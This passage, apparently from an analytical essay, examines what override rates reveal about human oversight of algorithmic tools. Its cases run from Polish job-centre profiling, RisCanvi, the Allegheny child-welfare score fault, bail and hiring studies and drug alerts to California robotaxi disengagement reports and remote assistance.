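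Equal override rates are even less informative. Ten officers who each override 3% of recommendations may share the same training and standards, or they may share a habit of confirming everything that doesn't look absurd. They may also be overriding different files, so two officers with override rates of 5% could differ on as many as 10% of cases. The office can measure their agreement by giving both officers the same files and having them work separately. Kappa is useful in this test because neither officer can copy the other, but even if it is high, both may have learned the same mistake.

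### The cost of a first judgment

A reviewer who must decide before seeing the AI's advice does the whole job unaided and then reviews the AI's answer as well. This removes much of the benefit for an office that bought the software to save time. The office could ask for first decisions in a random 5% of cases, which would be 20 of Ruth's 400 a month. But her software is wrong only 1% of the time, so the sample would contain about one wrong recommendation every five months, and calculating a reliable RSR would take years. Experimenters avoid this by including many more errors than the system normally makes, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but people may become more suspicious of an AI that is wrong half the time.

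Measuring reviewers this way may also make them more independent than they are on an ordinary day, because committing to an answer first is a form of the cognitive forcing described earlier. Most of the experimental evidence has the same problem, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected a first decision. Twenty of the 22 also used people without special expertise in the task, which makes the results harder to apply to caseworkers or doctors.

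It is unclear how much making a first decision before seeing the AI's recommendation changes people's behavior. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. One group saw the AI's recommendation from the start, and the other saw it only after making a first prediction. The study found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the baselines and benchmarks differed between the groups, so similar accuracy does not necessarily mean that both groups used the advice equally well.

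An office that doesn't want to change its reviewers' task can hide the software's recommendation in a random sample of files and compare the decisions with those in the remaining files. If reviewers refuse 12% of applications without the recommendation and 20% with it, the software is changing decisions, at least on average. The office would not learn which applicants the software affected, because no reviewer would have decided the same file both with and without the recommendation.

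## Whether people override the right cases

Few offices run such tests, so people debating human oversight tend to rely on whatever override rates agencies publish. Critics often cite the lowest rates as proof of rubber-stamping. In a few settings, researchers have compared overrides with later outcomes, or with an error discovered after the decisions were made.

### Near-zero rates in Poland and Spain

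From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. It scored the answers to 24 questions, eight taken from the office's records and the rest entered by a counsellor during an interview. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed people profiled, could get almost no support, and nobody could appeal against a profile. Counsellors were allowed to change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

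Some of this was probably rubber-stamping. Counsellors had to type a justification for every change, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes or less, which left an average of at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 answers the counsellor had to enter. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many counsellors treated the computer as the final decision-maker.

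But counsellors could also influence the profile without overriding it, because they chose which answers to enter. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, and homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client, and others looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. HIIG also describes counsellors who adjusted the profile to the client's expectations. A later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), reports that staff were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. A counsellor who entered the answers that led to the profile she wanted had no reason to override the result, so the log recorded agreement. This gave her some control, but not necessarily a desirable kind, since clients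 could not see what she ticked.

Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, a fact the 0.58% rate also leaves out. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed clients each, so if every client were profiled once, a 0.58% rate would mean only one or two changes per counsellor.

It is also unclear how many profiles needed changing. Internal ministry documents show that officials tuned the formula so that about 60% of people would land in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. They had no independent standard for which profile a person should have received, so there was no error rate to compare with the override rate. Staff left nearly all the program's results in place, even though 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to a government evaluation cited in *Poland*, an article by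 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions.

In 2018, Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, asked the Spanish Interior Ministry for information about VioGén, the ministry's tool for assessing the risk of gender violence. It later offered a free, confidential internal audit, which never took place, and in 2021 it began an external one (Eticas, 2024). To learn whether police officers were right to keep the tool's scores, an auditor would have to find out what happened to the women afterwards, not just how often officers kept the scores. Even then, the result could mislead, because if a high score brings police protection that prevents an attack, the score will look like a false alarm.

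Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to inform decisions about temporary leave and parole. It estimates, among other things, how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Prison staff enter information about each prisoner, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether the resulting risk level fits that information. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official says the validators agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". Eticas sees this kind of agreement as a sign that people mostly accept the algorithm's evaluation by default.

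An official report from 2014 allows a rough check. RisCanvi had rated 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. About 82% of the prisoners rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 11% of the prisoners reoffended and that the risk level did not match the outcome in about 41% of cases. If validators changed 5% of the levels, they could have corrected at most an eighth of those errors.

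Most of these errors were probably not mistakes that a validator could have found in the file. It can be reasonable to call a prisoner with a one-in-five chance of reoffending "medium risk", even though he will probably not reoffend. The data are also limited. According to Eticas, the report's detailed information about RisCanvi came from only 410 prisoners who received a temporary release in 2010, and the prison administration has revised the tool since then.

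Some evidence suggests that agreeing with RisCanvi is often sensible. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied it, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people, including professionals who work with RisCanvi, predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison. Their predictions became slightly more accurate when they could revise them after seeing the estimate of a machine-learning version of the tool. However, one of RisCanvi's creators co-wrote the paper, and no real prisoner's release depended on the predictions.

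The agreement figure also leaves out prisoners without a current risk level. Ara, in *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025), reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time because staff had not done one or it had expired after six months. Validators had no current output to accept or override for these prisoners.

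### The child-welfare score fault

The clearest field evidence that reviewers can recognize wrong outputs comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green noted this case as the exception in his otherwise pessimistic survey. When someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the case, that is, send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped screeners make this decision.

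The tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove each child from the home and how likely the hotline is to receive another report about the child. It converts both estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a screener can still close the case without an investigation if a supervisor approves.

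After the tool was introduced, the county discovered that it had been calculating some scores from wrong inputs, because some database queries had returned zeros instead of the correct values. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to correct, but a few were far off. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to recalculate the scores that screeners should have seen. They excluded cases without a score, cases that the law required the county to investigate and cases already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports to the hotline.

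If screeners had simply followed the display, cases with similar displayed scores would have led to investigations equally often, whether the scores were right or wrong. This is what happened instead:

| What the screener saw | Which cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| A score from 11 to 15 | The score was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score from 11 to 15 | The score was correct or too high | About 30% |
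| "Mandatory screen-in" | All cases with this label | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" | Cases that should not have had it | 57% |

Screeners were good at recognizing cases where the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, they screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

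Screeners were worse at recognizing overestimates than underestimates. They overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels. If these figures stand in for the catch rate and the false override rate, d′ is about 0.24, though the true value is somewhat higher because the 34% includes the mistaken labels. For displayed scores from 11 to 15, the same calculation gives a d′ of nearly 0.8 for recognizing scores that were too low. Except at the highest scores, screeners showed no clear sign of discounting scores that were too high.

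The screeners achieved this while still using the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, presumably because it had a fixed number of staff, but it chose different cases. It screened in 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%.

The social workers' later decisions support the screeners' judgment. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, the county opened a case and offered services to the family after more than half of the investigations, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range. Across all investigations, the share that led to a new case rose from 18% before the tool to 21% afterwards, and the share in which the family already had an open case rose from 19% to 23%.

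This evidence has several limits. The recalculated score is what the tool would have displayed with correct inputs, which is not the same as the right decision. The social workers' decisions are available only for families the county investigated, which is another instance of the selective labels problem. Those decisions are also official judgments rather than direct measures of harm to a child. Some recalculated scores differed from the displayed ones because the county's information changed as a case developed. If an investigation produced new records that raised the recalculated score, the screener would seem to have spotted an error that nobody could have seen at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

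The fault was also easier to correct because screeners had heard the call and could look up the correct records. Errors in the model itself, such as giving too much weight to past use of public services, would probably have been harder to recognize than missing records. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. However, some staff felt pressure to agree with the tool.

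Screeners could correct individual cases without realizing that the tool had a fault. They saw only a score, without an explanation or the inputs. The paper suggests that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have convinced screeners that they no longer needed to look at the original records.

### Judges, hiring managers and merchants

A bail judge has a harder task, because nobody yet knows whether a defendant will return to court or commit another crime. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a correct answer already exists, and have more often found algorithm aversion in forecasting tasks. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Every forecaster makes mistakes, so a judge who sees a few released defendants reoffend may conclude that the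 risk score is less accurate than it is.

A judge may still have good reasons to override a score. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish two kinds of influence that affect judges but not the algorithm. One is useful information missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse, and the other is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanour, which is of little use in predicting future behaviour. An override can improve on the score when it is based on useful information, but tends to make the decision worse when it is based on noise. The review finds that judges often override risk scores, that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help.

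Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their old habits. The additional releases also brought more missed court dates and crime before trial. This shows how little a recommendation may change when judges are free to disregard it. Because the study measured the effects of the law as a whole, it doesn't show whether judges were right to disregard the recommendation in individual cases.

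People can also override a tool more often for one group than for another. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a 2019 study by Alex Albright, found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely. Stevenson, by contrast, found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. Geography mattered in both studies, but it may not be the whole explanation, given Albright's finding about individual overrides. In Allegheny County, screeners were about equally willing to follow the mandatory label for black and white children.

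Research on sentencing in Maryland is a closer parallel to the child-welfare fault, because people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges were more likely to follow mistakes that made the recommended sentence for a violent offence too short, and tended to discount recommendations that were too long. An overall override rate would not have separated the errors they resisted from those they accepted.

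It is hard to measure whether bail judges override the right cases because a defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date, a problem known as selective labels. To address it, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the fact that cases reach bail judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or commit a crime. A lenient judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 18 do. The lenient judge's ten additional releases account for four more failures, which suggests what might have happened if the strict judge had released those people too. The paper's method is more elaborate, but it uses this kind of comparison to estimate how well each judge's overrides perform against the algorithm.

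It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random, like those of the random office in the earlier example. The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The paper offers suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. Banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but lose the contribution of the best judges, whom the court could not identify by override rates alone.

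Hiring managers in another study also made worse choices on average when they went against a recommendation. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but a manager could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. But among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who made more of these exceptions hired employees who left sooner.

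If managers had made exceptions mainly because they had information the test did not capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired at least as well as the others. The paper concludes that managers often overruled the test because of bias or error. A high override rate was therefore a bad sign in this setting, the opposite of the assumption behind a minimum threshold. The conclusion depends on using length of employment to measure the quality of a hire, so a manager who knowingly chose better workers who would leave sooner would look worse than she was. The result is also an average, and some exceptions may have been excellent decisions.

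An experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer that used a data-driven tool to help decide what to stock. Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased it for growth-stage products, whose sales were still rising, but reduced it for more established ones.

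This pattern makes sense if the tool relies on past sales. A part that fits a recent car model has little sales history, and a merchant may know something about future demand that is not yet in the data. For an older part, the tool has years of sales to learn from, and the merchant has less to add. The retailer could allow overrides only for growth-stage products. Its override rate would fall and, if the pattern held, its profits would rise. One retailer's experience may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests that an organization should ask where its reviewers know more than the system before deciding how freely they can override it.

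### Overridden drug alerts

The highest override rates come from medicine. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software typically checks the order against a set of rules and displays an alert if it finds a possible problem, such as an allergy or an interaction with another drug. The doctor overrides the alert by going ahead with the order. Most of these programs are much simpler than modern AI systems. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Poly and colleagues found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, in a 2020 review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

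These doctors would meet any minimum override rate, but a high rate can reflect either careful judgment or almost none. Suppose five out of 100 alerts concern a real danger. A perfect doctor would read all of them and override 95, while a colleague who dismissed every alert unread would override all 100 and miss all five real dangers. Their override rates would differ by only five percentage points.

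Doctors can drift toward the second pattern through alert fatigue. Many alerts concern minor risks or risks the doctor already knows about. For example, the software may warn about a drug combination every time the doctor renews the prescription, even if the patient has taken both drugs together for years under regular monitoring. Each alert interrupts the doctor's work, and dismissing it is nearly always harmless. After enough of these, the doctor may start dismissing alerts without reading them, including the few that matter. Adding more alerts as a precaution can make the problem worse, because the important ones become harder to pick out.

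People with automation bias accept nearly everything, while people with alert fatigue reject nearly everything. Both have stopped looking at individual cases, so their d′ is close to zero.

Researchers have reviewed patients' records to separate justified overrides from unjustified ones. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and reviewers judged that, on average, 53% of the overrides were appropriate. If that average held for all the overrides, clinicians overrode about 28 of every 100 alerts with good reason and 25 without.

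Clinicians overrode 77% of the alerts about patient allergies and 78% of those about drugs or doses that might be unsuitable for patients with poor kidney function. The reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. The override rates, which were nearly identical, therefore did not show how often clinicians were right to dismiss an alert. One possible reason more of the allergy overrides were appropriate is that allergy records often include old or mild reactions that do not rule out a drug, whereas a doctor may not have the patient's latest kidney results in mind.

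Poly and colleagues also found that the share of overrides judged appropriate varied widely between studies, from 29% to 100%. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in the alerts and patients, and some from differences in reviewers' criteria. Reviewers may also judge an override more harshly if they know that an injury followed it.

In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) linked overrides to patient harm. They examined 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug-related injuries followed 2.74 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were fewer than a fifth of the total but accounted for more than half of the actual or potential injuries. The study could not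 establish that following the alerts would have prevented these injuries. It also excluded alerts that clinicians accepted, so its data cannot be used to calculate a catch rate for the alerts as a whole.

A hospital that wants to reduce alert fatigue can use findings like these to decide which alerts to keep. It might stop displaying allergy alerts for old, mild reactions and make the kidney alerts harder to dismiss. Both changes would probably lower its override rate, but only the second would do so by leading doctors to change prescriptions.

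## Robotaxi disengagement reports and remote assistance

The operator of a self-driving test car acts only when something seems wrong, whereas doctors have to respond to every alert. This leaves no approvals to count, so companies compare the number of takeovers with the miles driven.

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, every year. Its Department of Motor Vehicles published the reports. According to Claims Journal (2020), they were the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public, although the companies questioned their value. California dropped the requirement in April 2026. By then, many robotaxis had no driver on board, and staff in remote centres helped them through confusing situations. The companies do not disclose how often staff step in.

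### What counted as a disengagement

Under Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement was the deactivation of autonomous mode because a failure was detected or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For a car without a driver, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

Every company with a testing permit had to report disengagements, including those testing cars without a driver. For each disengagement, the company described the cause in plain language and stated the type of road, whether a driver was on board, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode. It also reported each vehicle's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

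The reports left out a lot of driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation among what was excluded. The reports also left out systems below Level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A person must supervise these systems constantly, and they include most driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars.

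The most important exclusion was driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can offer its cars to the public as a finished product. Companies did not have to report disengagements during this driving, so the reports covered the experimental stage and stopped when the technology began to affect the most people.

Companies drove 4,498,066 test miles in California in the year to November 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). This total combines miles with a safety driver on board who could take the wheel (88%) and miles without one (12%).

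### From a takeover to a report

Suppose a test driver is supervising an autonomous car as it starts to pull out around a parked van. She sees a cyclist coming up from behind and takes the wheel. The car's log records that autonomous mode ended, but her employer still has to decide whether this meets the legal definition of a disengagement.

Before reporting a disengagement, a company has to decide why the test driver took over. The takeover doesn't count if she wanted to stop for lunch, but it probably does if she thought the car was about to hit a cyclist. If she only felt uneasy, the company must judge whether safety required her to act.

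Engineers may also replay the scene in a simulator to see what the car would have done without her. If the simulated car brakes in time, the company may conclude that Elena did not need to take over. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explained a proposed reform in April 2025, suggests that companies left some of these disengagements out of their reports. The reform would have made companies report disengagements whatever their simulations predicted, including those they later judged unnecessary. The DMV would have had little reason to specify this if companies had always reported them.

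A simulation can also be wrong, because its result depends on how the engineers expect the cyclist to behave. If the cyclist might have swerved, a takeover judged unnecessary might have been necessary. Finally, the company writes the description, and it could describe what happened to Elena as either "driver took over as a precaution" or "vehicle pulled out in front of a cyclist."

This filtering changes what the count measures. The override rate in Ruth's office includes both justified and unjustified overrides. If a company removes the takeovers it considers unnecessary, most of those left should be justified. The count then depends on how often the car makes dangerous mistakes and how many of them the driver catches. Suppose one company's cars make ten such mistakes in 100,000 miles and its drivers catch all of them, while another company's cars make 20 over the same distance and its drivers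 catch half. Both companies report ten disengagements, and the second company's ten missed mistakes may leave no public record unless they cause a collision.

The takeovers that companies left out of their reports would have been useful for judging the drivers. A simulation estimates what would have happened without the takeover, whereas a bail court that jails a defendant cannot observe what the defendant would have done if released. If companies had reported all takeovers with the simulation results, the public could have seen roughly what share were necessary, but still could not have calculated the drivers' catch rate, because that also requires finding the mistakes that nobody reacted to.

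### Miles per disengagement

Journalists and companies usually reported miles per disengagement, so a higher figure looked better. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) noted that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in a year. Two years later, Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021) reported that Waymo and its rival Cruise were almost level at the top of the list. The more recent figures for Nuro, which develops self-driving systems for other companies' vehicles, come from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that used the DMV's data.

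| Company | Year to 30 November | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2017 | About 5,600 |
| Waymo | 2018 | About 11,000 |
| Waymo | 2020 | 29,945 |
| Cruise | 2020 | 28,520 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 646 |

The California DMV warned that it had designed the reports to give some insight into each company's own operations, not to compare companies. The table therefore doesn't show that Waymo's cars in 2020 were 46 times better than Nuro's in 2025. Robohub called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. A company can also report a better figure without having a better car if it tests on quiet roads or tells its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over.

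Chance can also change the best performers' figures a lot, because they have so few disengagements. Suppose a company drives 600,000 miles and has 20 disengagements, or one every 30,000 miles. Even if nothing about its cars or drivers changed, it could easily have anywhere from 12 to 28 over the same distance the next year, so its published figure could be anywhere from 21,000 to 50,000 miles per disengagement. The 5% difference between Waymo's and Cruise's figures for 2020 is much too small to show which had the better cars.

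Nuro's disengagements rose from 103 in 210,544 miles in 2024 to 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, an increase too large to be explained by chance. Consumer Watchdog took this as a bad sign for a new robotaxi from Uber and the carmaker Lucid. That may be right, but new software, a new vehicle or more cautious drivers could also have caused the increase. The totals don't show the cause, although the descriptions of individual disengagements might help identify it.

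Crashes would be a more direct measure of safety, but serious ones are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. If F is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, one needs enough miles that cars with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

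n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. All the companies testing in California drove a combined 9 million miles or so in the year to November 2025. At that pace, they would need about 30 years to reach 275 million.

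Disengagements happen thousands of times more often than deaths, so a company can collect a useful number of them in a year. But they can be a poor guide to the risk of a fatal crash. A software update might halve the number of takeovers at confusing junctions without changing how the car reacts when a child runs into the road.

Rare disengagements make it just as hard to judge the test driver. At one disengagement every 30,000 miles, a driver who covers 100 miles per shift would have one about every 300 shifts. Her employer could not tell from that one event whether she was paying attention during the other 299 shifts.

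### Why California ended the reports

In April 2025, the California DMV planned to expand disengagement reporting. Companies would have reported disengagements monthly and sorted them into standard categories, including one for any time the test driver judged it appropriate to end autonomous mode. The only exceptions were disengagements the company expected because they were part of a planned test or the car had reached the boundary of its operating area. The DMV argued that the reports would help it discuss problems with companies and assess their applications to test without a driver.

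The industry unanimously opposed this plan, arguing that other measures were more closely connected to safety and that companies would have to report large numbers of routine events. The California DMV accepted these arguments. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it removed disengagement reporting because the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

This explanation fits the abandoned plan better than the old rule. The statement describes the old rule as covering every deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, but the legal definition covered only detected failures and takeovers required for safety. The old reports were a problem partly because they might include harmless events, and partly because companies had a lot of freedom to decide which events were harmless. The 2025 plan would have removed much of that freedom.

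The companies did have a reasonable objection to using takeovers as a safety score. If Elena takes over whenever she has the slightest doubt, her employer will look worse than a competitor whose drivers wait until the last second. A regulator that wants safe testing should not punish her caution. It could have kept the records while refusing to treat a low number as a success, but the new rules replace disengagements with other measures:

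| New measure | What the company reports | Human action it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Cases in which a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably and a test driver takes over | Takeovers that follow a malfunction |
| Immobilizations | Cases in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck and someone has to intervene | How someone moved the vehicle |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that reduces the speed by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher | None |
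| Miles travelled | Mileage in both testing and deployment | None |

Companies must also report crashes and any notices the police issue for traffic violations.

These measures are an improvement in one respect, because some also apply to deployed vehicles. The DMV had received reports of driverless cars stopping in the road in 2021 and 2022, and federal regulators began investigating Cruise over such incidents in December 2022. Companies did not then have to report these stops to the state. Under the DMV's 2025 proposal, companies would report how long each vehicle was stuck and how it was moved, with possible answers ranging from a remote assistant's command to a tow truck. These reports could reveal human help that disengagement reports often missed, since a car can be stuck while its autonomous mode is still on.

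But Elena's takeover would probably no longer appear in the public record. None of the car's parts had malfunctioned, she prevented a collision, and the car did not get stuck. Even if the car braked hard, the speed limit was too low for the event to count. The company's judgment still matters, because it might decide that the car's plan to pull out was a system failure. But the rules no longer require the company to report a takeover simply because the driver thought one was necessary.

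That loss matters more for judging whether the human is supervising the car than for judging whether the car works. A malfunction may come with a warning to take over. A driver who intervenes without a warning shows that she has been watching the road and forming her own judgment. The old reports recorded some of these cases, but too selectively to show how good the drivers were.

### Help from a distance

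Remote assistance replaces the person behind the wheel with someone who may be thousands of miles away. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote assistants at Aurora, a self-driving truck company, to dispatchers who advise human drivers. Aurora was one of seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

Waymo's letter to the senator shows how much driving now happens outside test programmes. The company was driving more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, while its test vehicles in California covered only about 3.3 million miles in the whole year to November 2025. At that pace, it would drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months. A company that drives this much can start to measure safety by counting crashes. Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury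 or death than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million miles. However, a crash rate measures the combined performance of the cars and the people who help them, not how much those people contribute.

A typical request to Waymo's staff begins when the car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle blocking its lane. The driving software sends the request to an available agent trained for that kind of problem. The software continues to drive while it waits, and it usually resolves the problem before the agent answers. When the agent does answer a question or suggest a path, the software checks the suggestion against current conditions and may reject it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent is then available to any other car.

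A safety driver can notice a mistake that the software has not detected, but Waymo's remote agents do not watch the cars between requests for help. If the software misreads a situation with high confidence, it will not request help, and even a skilled agent will have no chance to correct the error.

Someone outside the company may report a problem instead. A California law requires companies to have remote staff who can immobilize a driverless car, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs. The California DMV proposed that manufacturers certify by July 2026 that they meet these requirements and answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. A firefighter can therefore have remote staff stop a car even if its software has not requested help. This is a form of human control, but it depends on someone at the scene noticing the problem.

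A few companies also let remote staff move a car more directly. According to Tesla's letter, its operators can take temporary control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Most remote staff have no such control, and California treats them differently from remote drivers.

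The California DMV originally wanted every remote assistant to have a permit, as it considered their role critical to safety. It later dropped this requirement, accepting the companies' argument that assistants don't drive. It added that individual permits would be a burden because these workers may change jobs frequently. Remote drivers still need a permit.

### The number nobody would disclose

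Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote sessions occurred, per mile or per trip, and what share of them led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. That share would have been close to an override rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, found that all seven companies declined to say how often people helped.

Aurora wrote that the frequency of remote assistance "varies" and that the company was confident in its procedures. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that its rate changed too quickly to predict future performance and that figures from different companies were not comparable. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality as reasons for not disclosing its rate, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, explained in its letter how its remote assistance works but did not give a rate.

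Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These figures are shares of all interactions, not rates per mile, so they don't show how much the cars' dependence on people changed. The total number of interactions would have fallen by almost 90% if the number of other interactions stayed the same, but the percentages would be the same if the total stayed constant and other interactions rose more than ninefold.

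Waymo gave the most detailed defence of withholding its figures. It keeps internal figures by city and time of day but considers them trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the number of requests is not important for understanding how well its software performs, because the software resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. This is a good reason not to treat every request as a rescue. But the senator had also asked how often human input changed the driving plan, which would have excluded requests the car resolved on its own, and Waymo declined to provide that figure too.

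Waymo disclosed enough to calculate an upper limit on how much help its remote agents gave. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars, which adds up to 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 paid trips a week, that is at most about 106 seconds per trip, assuming the agents never paused between requests. They could not have been guiding the cars for most of the journey, but they could have given ten short answers per trip or only one answer every ten trips.

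May Mobility's concern about comparisons is harder to dismiss, since California's disengagement figures were also hard to compare across companies. One company might count every request for remote assistance, while another might count only those a person answered. A regulator could reduce this problem by defining a session and asking companies to report how many requests their vehicles made, how many a person answered, and how many answers changed what the vehicle did. Companies would then be counting the same events, although differences in routes and weather would still affect the figures.

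The frequency of requests alone would not show whether the help was good. A company could reduce the number of requests by improving its software or by raising the threshold at which its cars ask for help. Some companies already check the quality of the answers. Waymo says in its letter that it evaluates agents on correctness and handling time and reviews a sample of their work. Tesla audits random requests, and May Mobility looks for sessions that its staff could have handled better. These companies may therefore have some of the evidence the public lacks, including how often their staff give wrong answers.

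### When the car can reject the human's advice

In remote assistance, a person often makes the suggestion and the software decides whether to follow it, the reverse of the arrangement in Ruth's office. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Nuro's can override inputs that might create a danger. Zoox told the senator that its cars would not follow guidance based on outdated images if the guidance conflicted with reality.

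This arrangement has advantages because the agent sees the scene through cameras and with a slight delay, while the car has current information from all its sensors. But a count of remote sessions would exaggerate human control if it included sessions in which the car rejected the agent's advice. None of the seven letters includes a rejection rate.

Sometimes the roles are closer to those in Ruth's office. Motional's cars may propose a plan for a remote agent to approve or replace, and May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's usual limits. A high approval rate would be as ambiguous for these agents as it is for Ruth and Daniel.

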